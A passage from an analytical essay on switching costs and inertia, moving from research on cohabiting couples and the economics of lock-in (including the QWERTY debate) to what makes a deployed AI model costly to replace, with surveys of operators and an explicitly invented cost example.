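Neither comparison quite tests inertia, because the theory concerns what would have happened if the woman who moved in at 21 had kept dating the same man while living apart. She might have left him at 23, or married him at 25 with fewer doubts. A woman who married at 21 had made an even bigger commitment at the same age, and a woman who moved in at 25 may not have met her husband until she was 24. The right comparison is with couples who had been together equally long but kept separate homes, including those who never married.

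A European study supports trial marriage more strongly. In *Premarital cohabitation and divorce*, Kulu and Boyle first found the usual pattern, with couples who had cohabited before marriage more likely to separate. After the study controlled for observed and unobserved characteristics, those couples were significantly less likely to separate than couples who had married directly. Inertia predicts the opposite, at least if it outweighs what couples learn by living together.

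Correcting for unmeasured traits requires assumptions about how they affect both cohabitation and divorce, so the reversal is less certain than a simple difference in rates. Cohabitation may also mean something different where it is a widely accepted alternative to marriage. Still, if the inertia theory describes something general about shared homes, it should also hold outside the United States.

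### What may be carried over to AI

In another essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Stanley and Rhoades count ten or more studies that support predictions of the inertia theory. Seven of these studies, using at least six different samples, test whether commitment before moving in matters. Stanley and Rhoades also argue that inertia and selection are compatible, since a harder exit matters most for couples already at risk.

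This count probably overstates how much independent evidence there is. Most of the supporting studies come from the researchers who proposed the theory, and several use the same panel. *Testing a Relationship Is Probably the Worst Reason to Cohabit* describes it as 1,294 unmarried adults surveyed 11 times between 2007 and 2012. The aggression study used this panel, the 2012 study and *Stuck on you* report the same number of people, and the 2026 study of reasons for moving in covers the same years and number of surveys. If the panel was unusual, all of these results could be affected. The 2023 report also discloses that Stanley co-owns a company that sells relationship education.

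Stanley and Rhoades accept that nobody can prove causation here without assigning people to cohabit at random. The next best thing would be a natural experiment. If rents suddenly doubled in one city, separating would become harder for couples there, however well matched they were. If the inertia explanation is right, fewer couples who were already living together would then break up, and more of those who married would later divorce. A change in how the law divides a couple's property could provide a similar test. The studies above compare couples who chose their own living arrangements, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

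The evidence that constraints keep people in relationships is much stronger than the evidence that inertia causes the divorce gap. Constraints predict staying even among equally dedicated people, and living together strongly predicts staying with an aggressive partner, although selection may explain some of this. The divorce gap has several other plausible causes, and at least one European analysis reverses it. A reasonable starting assumption for AI is therefore that ties can keep people using a system they know is harmful, at least until the harm is bad enough to make them leave. Research on couples only modestly supports the further idea that an organisation is safer if it chooses a system before depending on it, so that idea needs evidence from organisations themselves.

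## When switching costs keep a faulty product in use

Economists expect a customer to leave a product only when the gain from the alternative exceeds the cost of switching. A customer can therefore keep a product they know is faulty, much as constraints can hold a couple in a poor match. Unlike in most couples, the person who decides whether to leave a harmful product may not be the person it hurts.

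### Types of switching cost

Klemperer's examples of switching costs include the time it takes to learn new software, the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, and the free trips frequent flyers give up if they change airline. Marketing researchers often sort such costs into three types, and *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs* calls this classification arguably the most accepted. Procedural costs are the time and effort of changing. Financial costs are losses a customer can quantify, such as the free trips. Relational costs are the discomfort of ending a relationship, for instance with an adviser who has handled the customer's affairs for years.

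Procedural, relational and financial switching costs seem to affect unhappy customers differently. *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction, repurchase intentions* (Blut, Frennea and colleagues, 2015) pooled 233 results from more than 133,000 customers. Procedural and relational costs weakened the link between satisfaction and buying again, while financial costs strengthened it. The most likely reason for the weaker link is that some dissatisfied customers stay because switching is a nuisance or because they are attached to the supplier. But satisfaction concerns the customer's own experience, and customers can be satisfied with a product that injures other people.

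Varian writes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that switching costs can make changing supplier "virtually unthinkable". He cites a study in which installing a company-wide business system cost eleven times the price of the software, because of equipment upgrades, consultants and retraining. A company that replaced the system would presumably have to pay much of that again. But a much smaller cost can keep a product in use if the alternative is only slightly better.

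### Network effects, sunk costs and habit

Customers also stay with products because of network effects, which can look like switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the two. Switching costs arise when customers want their own purchases to be compatible with one another, and network effects arise when they want compatibility with other users. Railway companies face both. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, they are reluctant to change the width of their track unless neighbouring lines do the same. If every neighbour converted, the network effect would no longer hold a company back, because it could follow without losing through traffic. It would still face the switching cost of moving its own rails.

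A sunk cost is one that a customer cannot recover by staying or by leaving. Suppose a firm spent $2 million training its staff on one program, and retraining them on a rival program would cost $500,000. Only the $500,000 is a switching cost, because the $2 million is gone whether or not the firm switches. A manager who refuses to switch because of the $2 million is making a mistake, and cheaper retraining might not change their mind.

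Habit is harder to separate from switching costs because researchers usually infer both from repeat purchases. Farrell and Klemperer cite Matthew Shum's study of breakfast cereals, in which the average implied cost of changing brands was $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Pouring a different cereal takes no extra effort, so most of that figure probably reflects habit or something like it.

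Benjamin Handel's 2013 study of health insurance at a large American employer found the same thing with much more money at stake. Employees had to choose a plan one year, and in later years they stayed in it unless they asked to change. Prices then shifted so much that, for some employees, one plan became worse than another whatever treatment they needed. Most of those employees stayed in the worse plan. Handel estimated that employees behaved, on average, as though changing plans cost them about $2,000. This estimate combines inattention with the real trouble of changing. Many employees had probably not looked at the alternatives, since filling in a form doesn't cost $2,000.

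In a 2000 study of television viewers, Moshkin and Shachar found a way to distinguish switching costs from a lack of information about the alternatives. A viewer who knows what is on every channel but finds changing a nuisance is more likely to change when another channel shows something good, while a viewer who doesn't know what else is on can react only to the programme they are already watching. By this test, 72% of viewers behaved as if they had switching costs and 28% as if they lacked information. Choosing a channel is a trivial decision, so the percentages may not apply to other decisions, but the test could. An organisation held back only by switching costs should be more likely to leave when a much better rival appears, while an inattentive one should react only when its own product gets worse.

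A warning might therefore be enough to move an inattentive customer, but not one who has already worked out that leaving costs too much.

### The exit rule

Shapiro and Varian (1998) work through the rule for internet providers in *Switching Costs*. Every provider charges *p* per month, a new provider takes *d* off the first month, and changing provider causes inconvenience worth *s*. Prices are the same from the second month onwards, so only the first month matters. Staying costs *p* that month and leaving costs *p* − *d* + *s*, so the customer leaves if *d* is greater than *s*.

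Competition pushes the discount up until it just covers the switching cost. Providers recover the money through a higher monthly price:

*p* = *c* + *s* × *r*/(1 + *r*)

Here *c* is the monthly cost of serving a customer and *r* is the monthly interest rate. If the switching cost is $50 and the interest rate is 1% a month, customers pay about 50 cents a month more than the service costs to provide. In the simplest case, the discount they received at the start exactly offsets this, so switching costs leave them no worse off. Klemperer thinks switching costs usually do leave customers worse off, partly because firms with captive customers have less reason to compete for each other's customers.

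A rival can also pay for the move. *Recognizing Lock-In*, the slides accompanying Shapiro and Varian's book *Information Rules*, gives an example in which switching costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. If the new provider expects to make $100 from the customer, it can cover both costs and still profit, so the customer moves. If it expects to make only $70, which is less than the $75 total, the customer stays.

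### When the fault harms other people

None of these calculations includes harm to anyone except the customer. To include it, let *G* be the gain in performance from the alternative, *H* the expected harm that leaving would avoid, *t* the share of that harm that falls on whoever makes the decision, and *S* the switching cost. The decider leaves if

*G* + *tH* > *S*

Suppose a delivery company uses route-planning software that sends its vans too fast down residential streets. Over the next few years, a rival program would save the company $0.5 million in fuel and wages and prevent accidents that would cost $20 million in total. The company would bear a tenth of the accident costs, through fines and insurance premiums, and the people its vans hit would bear the rest. Switching would cost the company $5 million.

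The company would gain 0.5 + (0.1 × 20) = $2.5 million by leaving, which is less than the $5 million switching would cost, so it stays. Leaving would be worth $20.5 million to society and would still cost only $5 million. The company might agree that the software is dangerous, and it would choose the safer program if it were choosing afresh with equal set-up costs for both.

A change in either *t* or *S* can reverse the company's choice (amounts are in millions of dollars):

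| Share of harm the company bears (*t*) | Switching cost (*S*) | Company's gain from leaving (*G* + *tH*) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.5 | Stay |
| 30% | 5 | 6.5 | Leave |
| 10% | 2 | 2.5 | Leave |
| 0% | 2 | 0.5 | Stay |

With a switching cost of $5 million, the company switches if it bears more than 22.5% of the harm. If it bears 10%, it switches only if the switching cost is below $2.5 million. If it bears none, even a switching cost of $2 million is enough to keep it from switching.

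If the company bore all of the harm, it would face the same choice as society. It would keep the dangerous program only if leaving cost more than $20.5 million, and in that case replacing the program would do less good than it cost. So switching costs can make a company keep a product that society would be better off replacing only if some of the harm falls on other people or the company underestimates it. For example, suppose a company bears half of the harm and believes the total is $5 million when it is $20 million. It will expect to gain only $3 million by leaving, and will stay.

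Who bears the harm can matter even more than this example suggests, because *t* can be negative. When a policyholder believes a letter from their insurer that wrongly says they aren't covered, the insurer saves the cost of the claim. Unless enough people complain, the insurer may profit from the fault.

Competition between suppliers may not solve the problem either. The maker of the safer program could offer to pay some of the delivery company's switching costs, but only as much as it expected to earn from the company. It would earn more by preventing accidents only to the extent that the delivery company would pay for safety, and a company that bears a tenth of the harm won't pay much.

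The switching cost may also be larger for the company than for society. Farrell and Klemperer point out that some switching costs are contractual. If $2 million of the delivery company's $5 million were a cancellation fee, the old supplier would receive that money, and the change would cost society only $3 million.

### Waiting for a better successor

Even a company that would gain by leaving now may prefer to wait. Suppose the delivery company's switching cost is $2 million and the safer program's benefits are spread evenly over five years. Each year the company would gain $0.1 million in performance and avoid $0.4 million in accident costs. If it leaves now, it gains $2.5 million over five years and spends $2 million, for a net gain of $0.5 million.

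Suppose that a third program will come out in a year, as safe as the rival and worth $0.3 million a year in performance. If the company waits for it, it gains $0.7 million a year for four years, or $2.8 million, which leaves it $0.8 million ahead after the switching cost. If it moved to the rival now and to the new program in a year, it would pay the switching cost twice and end up $0.7 million worse off than if it never moved. So it waits, and in that year its vans cause accidents that cost $4 million, of which other people bear $3.6 million. Society gains $15.2 million when the company waits, but would have gained $18.5 million if it had moved to the rival at once.

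This reasoning doesn't justify waiting forever. If a fourth program were due a year after the third and offered the same further improvement, waiting for it would leave the company only $0.7 million ahead, with just three years left to benefit, so the company would move when the third program came out. But if the third program kept being delayed, or each new announcement promised a bigger improvement than the last, the company could put off leaving several times, with a sensible reason each time.

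Switching costs can also change while a customer waits. According to *Recognizing Lock-In*, lock-in from durable equipment usually declines with time because the equipment wears out and the customer has to replace it anyway, while lock-in from training and stored data grows. A company whose on-board computers need replacing next year may find it cheaper to change programs then. But if the main obstacle is what its dispatchers have learned about the old program, switching will probably cost more next year than now.

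### Whether markets lock in bad products

The exit rule allows a faulty product to survive, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Economists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using the layout of the typewriter keyboard as their example.

David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that accidents in the nineteenth century left typists stuck with an inferior layout. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. As late as 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival typewriters, such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had no typebars to jam and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. By 1905 the main makers of those machines also offered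 QWERTY.

In David's account, the turning point was touch typing, which people first developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. August Dvorak patented a new layout in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, but hardly anybody switched. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", but added that one story couldn't show how common such cases were.

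The economist Brian Arthur showed mathematically how an early lead can become permanent. Suppose people choose between products A and B one at a time. Half of them value A by 3 points more than B, the other half value B by 3 points more than A, and each earlier buyer of a product adds 1 point to its value. People choose the product they prefer at first, but if enough A-lovers happen to arrive early to put A four buyers ahead, everyone after them will choose A, including people who prefer B. This would happen even if B would have improved more with wide use. Each person buys only once, so nobody in this example has a switching cost. Arthur's argument is therefore about network effects and similar advantages of wide use.

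Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the main experiment of the Navy report they examined, 14 typists spent 83 hours retraining on Dvorak's keyboard, and their average speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the experimenters compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak typists, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY improvement by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment himself.

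These serious flaws leave David without good evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was much faster, but they don't show that the two keyboards were equally good. Other work also favours the sceptics. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of a market staying with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. However, people in a laboratory market haven't spent years learning to use one of the products.

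Farrell and Klemperer calculate what QWERTY would cost typists even if it were only slightly worse than the alternative. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY slows them down by 5%, they lose about 1% of their earnings. People who already know QWERTY might reasonably decide that retraining isn't worth it. New typists have nothing to unlearn, but they choose QWERTY too, so they must value using the same keyboard as everyone else at 1% of their earnings or more. The calculation assumes the disputed 5%, but it shows that a network effect can preserve a product even among people with no switching costs.

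The two sides are partly answering different questions. In a later reply to critics, David separated whether early events shaped an outcome from whether that outcome left people worse off than they would otherwise have been. QWERTY's history may well have decided which keyboard people use today without making them much worse off. Klemperer adds that even if QWERTY was the best keyboard available in the 1800s, a better one might have come along later, and it is hard to see what could have persuaded early typists to wait for it. He also thinks Liebowitz and Margolis are probably in a minority in doubting that network effects matter much in general.

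Evidence of lock-in is therefore not evidence that a product is bad. *Managing Lock-In*, a chapter of *Information Rules*, mentions companies locked into systems that are "inferior, orphaned, or monopolistically supplied", and these are separate problems. A company could pay a monopoly price for an excellent system, or use one that works well but that nobody maintains any more. Customers may also keep a bad product for reasons other than switching costs, like the insurer that has no better model to buy.

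The keyboard dispute also concerns a product whose faults mostly harm its buyers. A slow keyboard wastes typists' time and their employers' money, so someone with a much faster one could profit by paying for the retraining. Nobody could profit in the same way from preventing the delivery company's accidents, because most of the benefit would go to pedestrians, who aren't customers of either software maker. The sceptics' case is therefore less reassuring for products that harm outsiders. But QWERTY isn't evidence that such products persist either, since the worst fault David alleged was slow typing.

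## What makes a deployed AI system costly to replace

The exit rule uses a single number for the switching cost, but for an AI system that number is the sum of many smaller costs. Which of them apply depends on whether the operator is leaving a model version, leaving a developer or giving up AI for the task.

### Prompts written for one model

Operators usually develop prompts by trial and error. They write instructions, notice that the model keeps getting something wrong, add a sentence to stop it, and try again. After a year, a prompt may contain dozens of these corrections, all written for one model. Another model makes different mistakes, so some of the corrections will do nothing and a few may cause new errors. Operators have to rework the prompt when they change versions, and presumably have to rework more of it when they change developers.

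In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe what happened when Tursio, the company they work for, tested newer models in its product, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio built the product in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, which passed all of its tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. For example, both newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as being about dates, and GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that Tursio's software could not interpret. After Tursio rewrote its prompts with more explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

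Tursio could not have kept the old model, because OpenAI was withdrawing it. OpenAI gave a year's notice for GPT-4-32k and only three months' for GPT-4.5-preview. Developers that retire models force operators to take on the work and expense of changing versions. This also limits how long inertia can keep an operator on a faulty version. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has no such deadline.

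Experiments that move prompts between models have had mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, using 400 reasoning questions. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and the models gave the same answers as before to about 90% of the questions. The prompts did little harm, but most of the improvement they had brought to the first model did not carry over. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts optimised for other models. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved 17.6% of the puzzles with a prompt from a weaker model, up from 14.5%.

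Averages like these can hide complete failures. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible while keeping them working on a given model, then tried the shortened prompts on other models. The prompt shortened for one mid-sized Qwen model worked on none of the other five, while almost all the shortened prompts worked on a larger Qwen model. An operator with 300 prompts might therefore find that most of them work on a new model, but it can't tell in advance which ones will fail, so it has to test them all.

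The same is true when a developer updates its own model. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each question 50 times. Even where the average score rose, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions, meaning that its success rate on each fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. Asking each question once would not have been enough to establish any of the 457 changes they found, whether gains or losses. They deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so the percentages would probably be lower for routine work.

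Part of the damage was in the formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice the difference, but software that expects an exact format could stop working. For the insurer whose claims letters cite false exclusions, a new version might fix that fault but produce letters that the claims software can't file.

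### Fine-tuned models, embeddings and memory

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on an operator's own examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The changed weights work only with the model they came from, and if that model is closed, they usually stay on the developer's servers. An operator that switches to another version or developer can reuse its examples to train the new model, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

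Fewer large firms now fine-tune their models. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of technology executives by a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in OpenAI. Companies in the survey saw less need to fine-tune because better models did almost as well with a good prompt and plenty of background material. Companies can also move prompts more easily than fine-tuned models. The firm's next survey, described in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found the same trend among large companies, though start-ups often still fine-tune open models.

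Text embeddings also make a system harder to replace, though less visibly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Software uses it to find the stored passages closest in meaning to a question. The insurer might use embeddings to look up the relevant policy clauses before its model writes a letter. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that embeddings from two versions of the same model were incompatible in practice. An operator that changes its embedding model therefore has to re-embed every stored document.

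The paper calls the cost of re-embedding prohibitive, but the prices it cites, $0.02 to $0.13 per million tokens, suggest that most operators could easily afford it. If the insurer has 400,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, re-embedding them would cost between $16 and $104. A company with a billion such documents would pay $40,000 to $260,000 and wait several days. The embedding model is also usually separate from the model that writes the text, so an operator can often replace one and keep the other. It mainly has to pay for re-embedding when it leaves a developer altogether.

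To avoid re-embedding, Vejendla (2025, *Drift-Adapter*) trained a small adapter that converts questions from the new model's format into the old one's, and reported 95 to 99% of the search quality of a full re-embedding with less than a hundredth of the computation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When the Bill Falls*) object that an operator should compare the adapter with the old model it already has. In one of their examples, the old model found 83% of the relevant documents and the new one 88%. An adapter therefore had to reach about 95% of the new model's quality to match the old model, but the best of five types reached 64%.

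Zhao and colleagues also point out that an operator can't retire the old index until it has re-embedded every document, so different re-embedding methods only change when the operator does this work. They can still improve search a lot in the meantime. One method, which re-embeds documents as searches retrieve them, nearly matched the new model's search quality after re-embedding 26% of the collection.

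Stored memory is similar. Many assistants keep notes on their users, and if the notes are in plain text, another model can read them. Some systems store what they learn about a person as numbers tuned to one model instead. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes personalised prompts of this kind, which become useless when the operator replaces the model, and proposes a small converter to carry them over. Memory mostly ties operators and users to a developer, though memory in this second form could also make it harder to change version. (Users can also become attached to the model itself, which no export file can carry over.)

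### Tests, tools and approvals

An operator needs tests to change models safely, but it may have calibrated them to the old model. The crudest tests compare new output with the old model's answers, so they count harmless rewording as failure. Other tests use an AI model as a judge, and that model can change too.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, then compared the grades with people's. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. If the insurer changed its letter-writing model and its judge together, it couldn't tell whether a lower score meant worse letters or a stricter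 judge.

Good tests make a model cheaper to replace because the operator can reuse them on the next one. For example, software that checks every exclusion cited in a letter against the customer's policy would work whether a model or a person wrote the letter. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that firms keep a fixed set of important cases, run it whenever the supplier or model version changes, and look for new factual errors or weakened refusals without requiring identical wording.

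Replacing a model is harder when it works as an agent, meaning that it acts by calling tools, for instance to look up a policy or issue a payment. The operator decides which tools the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval, and bases those decisions on experience with one model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents built on three different models complied with their rules under pressure 94 to 97% of the time, and swapping the model shifted compliance by up to 3.3 percentage points. A shift of that size might not matter for drafting letters, but it could for issuing payments.

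Models also differ in how they handle the material an agent gives them. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus left out all the tests embedded in a piece of Rust code, while the fourth kept all 28. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude model answered in JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Any of these differences could break the next step in an automated process. One executive told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that all the company's prompts had been "tuned for OpenAI", that instructions for agents ran to many pages, and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time.

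In regulated work, a new model may also need new approval. *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a 2026 report by the IBM Institute for Business Value, notes that replacing a model in banking or pharmaceuticals can trigger new validation, audits and compliance checks. These checks make sense because the original approval covered the tested system, but they also delay safer replacements. If the insurer's regulator took four months to review a new model, the approved one could keep inventing exclusions during that time unless the insurer corrected or suspended it. Operators may need approval at all three levels, since returning to human writers also changes the process.

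### Staff habits and lost skills

People who work with a model learn what it tends to get wrong. *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) lists retraining staff and rewriting documentation and procedures among the costs of a forced upgrade. At the insurer, experienced claims handlers may know to check every exclusion. If a new model made its mistakes in the payment dates instead, the handlers would be looking in the wrong place for a few weeks. Staff can therefore reasonably prefer a model whose faults they know, even when the new one makes fewer errors. They usually have little to relearn when moving to a new version and more when changing developers.

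Losing people who can do the work unaided matters most at the third level of exit. People who stop practising get worse, and *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people who only supervise a system can lose the awareness they need to notice when it fails. Organisations also stop training beginners, because AI now does the simple tasks beginners used to learn on. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) predicts this in cybersecurity. It quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

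Rohde (2026) explains in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* why managers may not notice that their organisation is losing skills. They see plausible output and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it, so they hire fewer people. Because the output continues, nobody discovers what the organisation can no longer do until something breaks.

Kim and colleagues focus on lost skills in their position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that AI safety research has concentrated on making models behave as people intend and on regulating AI's social effects, and neglected the danger of depending on AI at all. Their scenarios range from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure, and they think service disruptions or geopolitical conflicts could make the damage much worse. They suggest how individuals, societies and governments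 might prepare.

Their scenarios mostly concern AI that becomes unavailable or compromised, rather than a faulty model that keeps running. In an outage, the insurer would discover on the first morning that nobody could write the letters, but with a faulty model it might not find out until it had already decided to stop using the model. The same skills matter for correction, because whoever signs off each refusal has to be able to recognise a false exclusion.

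The argument about deskilling rests on limited evidence. Kim and colleagues rely on scenarios, and Rohde describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis. The cybersecurity paper cites studies from medicine in which reliance on AI made practitioners less able to work independently. These studies support the claim that skills fade, but an operator planning to stop using a system would also need to know how quickly they fade and how long they take to rebuild.

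### An invented bill

This example uses entirely invented figures to show how these costs add up. Suppose the insurer sends 200,000 claims letters a year. Its system uses 300 prompts, a small fine-tuned model that sorts incoming claims, and 400,000 stored documents. Specialists cost $800 a day and claims staff cost $300. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Source of cost | New version | New developer | Back to people |
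|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 24 | 144 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Embeddings | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Tests | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| Tools and permissions | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Stored memory | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Approval | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Staff habits | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Recruiting and training writers | 0 | 0 | 529 |
| **Total** | **100** | **396** | **565** |

The prompt figures assume a day's work per prompt, with 30 prompts needing work for a new version and 180 for a new developer. The 40 claims handlers each need one day to get used to a new version and four days for a new developer's model. Most of the other entries are specialists' time. Leaving the developer takes 435 days of specialists' time, which would occupy a team of four for about five months. Nearly all the cost of replacing the embeddings is also specialists' time, since the computing costs about $100.

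A person can write 40 letters a day, so the insurer would need 23 writers. It would spend $5,000 recruiting each of them and pay for 60 days of training. Their wages after that, about $1.5 million a year, are a running cost rather than a switching cost, so in the exit rule they would reduce the gain from leaving.

The last column depends heavily on timing. In the first year, the former writers still work elsewhere in the company and might need only ten days' practice each, so going back to human writers would cost about $105,000. Once they have left the company, it would cost $565,000.

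### What operators report

Surveys of operators give conflicting results on how hard it is to switch. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Zapier of 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. 41% of respondents thought they could change AI supplier in two to five business days, and 89% within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to migrate, and only 42% of those said it went smoothly.

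Zapier sells software for connecting applications and swapping AI models, and the article recommends it, so the company benefits if switching looks harder than customers expect. The two results don't contradict each other, because a migration could take twice the planned effort and still finish within a month. For the remaining 58%, the attempt either failed or took significantly more effort than expected. The article doesn't separate the operators that failed to switch, which may still be using the old system, from those that switched with difficulty.

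IBM, which also sells products meant to make switching easier, surveyed 1,000 senior executives through its Institute for Business Value between February and April 2026 and got more pessimistic answers. Of those surveyed, 71% thought it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model, and 56% said moving core AI systems to another supplier would take at least six months. Among those who had switched or tried to in the past two years, 75% said it had been difficult.

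Some of the gap between four weeks and six months probably comes from differences between the survey questions. Zapier asked about AI suppliers in general, which could include a chatbot subscription, while IBM's six-month figure concerned core systems. Executives may also be guessing, since only 9% of IBM's respondents said they had an excellent understanding of what their AI systems depended on.

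Neither survey asked directly about the third level of exit. The closest figures come from Flanigan, who reports that 27% of respondents relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations, and that only 6% could stop using their main supplier's AI without interruption. The surveys also don't show how many operators had stayed with a system they considered unsafe.

### Gateways, several models and AI-run migration

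Several developments are making it easier to switch, especially at the first two levels. One is the model gateway, software that sits between an operator's applications and its models. The applications send every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for whichever model the operator has chosen. OpenRouter, the marketplace whose prices appeared earlier, is one such gateway. a16z reports that OpenRouter serves more than five million developers and connects them to over 300 models from more than 60 providers.

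The head of AI at Sri Lanka Telecom told the IBM Institute for Business Value that frequent changes by suppliers had forced the company to keep reworking its products. The company built its own gateway and can now switch models with little effect on its applications. However, a gateway only removes the work of rewriting the connection. The new model may still work poorly with the old prompts, and an operator with hundreds of applications behind one gateway has to test all of them.

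More operators are also using models from more than one developer. In the January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of 100 large companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company with a second supplier has already agreed a contract, completed a security review and trained some staff, so it can move a task to that supplier more cheaply than a company without one.

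A company with three models may still lack a substitute for any one of them, though. The 2025 survey found that companies bought from several developers mainly because different models were good at different things. If the insurer uses one model for letters and another for programming, it may never have tested the second on letters. In IBM's ranking of the reasons for having several suppliers, fragmentation within the organisation came first and a deliberate wish to reduce risk came last. Both a16z surveys concluded that switching costs were rising. They noted that many OpenAI customers still used older models because these worked "well enough", which could equally mean that the customers were satisfied.

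AI agents that carry out migrations may matter more than gateways or second suppliers. Changing developer can mean rewriting the software around a model, and some companies already have AI write most of their software. The chief technology officer of one fast-growing software company told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that AI wrote nearly 90% of its code, up from 10–15% a year earlier.

The need to rewrite code has long kept customers with their software suppliers. Stephen Messer, an entrepreneur with business interests in the field, argues in a Fortune opinion piece, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026), that AI developers are trying to hold customers through inertia, as Oracle did. Oracle's databases supported a standard language, but Oracle also offered its own extension. Customers who had written decades of business rules in that extension could leave only by rewriting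 them all. Rewriting becomes a smaller obstacle if agents can do most of it.

Agents could also do much of the work of replacing an AI model. Tripathi and colleagues describe a simple loop that runs the tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. Tursio did this partly by hand in 2025. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) proposes a way to automate it that starts from the old prompt and uses feedback on both what already works and what fails. Without feedback on what works, the automatic edits can quickly delete instructions that the prompt needs.

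The two rewrites are favourable cases, since people are more likely to publish their successes. An agent that translates a program can also check its work by running the old program's tests on the new one. But an agent that moves the insurer's prompts to a new supplier can pass every test and still leave the false exclusions in place if no test covers them.

### Which costs are falling and which are rising

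Suppose agents cut the cost of moving prompts, embeddings, tools and memory in the invented bill by four-fifths. Leaving the developer would then cost $236,000 instead of $396,000, with about two-thirds of the new total going to tests, approval and staff habits. Going back to people would still cost about $552,000, because agents don't make it much cheaper to hire and train 23 writers.

Several of the costs of replacing a deployed AI system seem to be falling. Gateways have made connections cheaper to change, coding agents probably make software cheaper to rewrite, and prompts are becoming cheaper to move. Fine-tuning also ties fewer large companies to a particular model than it once did. Re-embedding was never expensive for most operators. The trend in testing costs is less clear, because agents can run more tests for less money, but people still have to decide what counts as acceptable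 output.

Agents help reduce switching costs but also add to them. Replacing a model affects more steps as operators give models longer tasks and more tools, which is why the a16z surveys found switching costs rising even as companies added suppliers. Approval will probably cost more in total as AI spreads through regulated work. The loss of skills is likely to be the most persistent cost because it grows with every year nobody practises, though nobody seems to have measured how fast.

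Operators are probably becoming freer to change versions and developers for simple tasks, but less free to stop using AI. Switching models doesn't help if they all share a fault. An operator that can't correct such a fault needs people who can do the work instead, but it has stopped training them.

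## Two institutions that tried to remove a system

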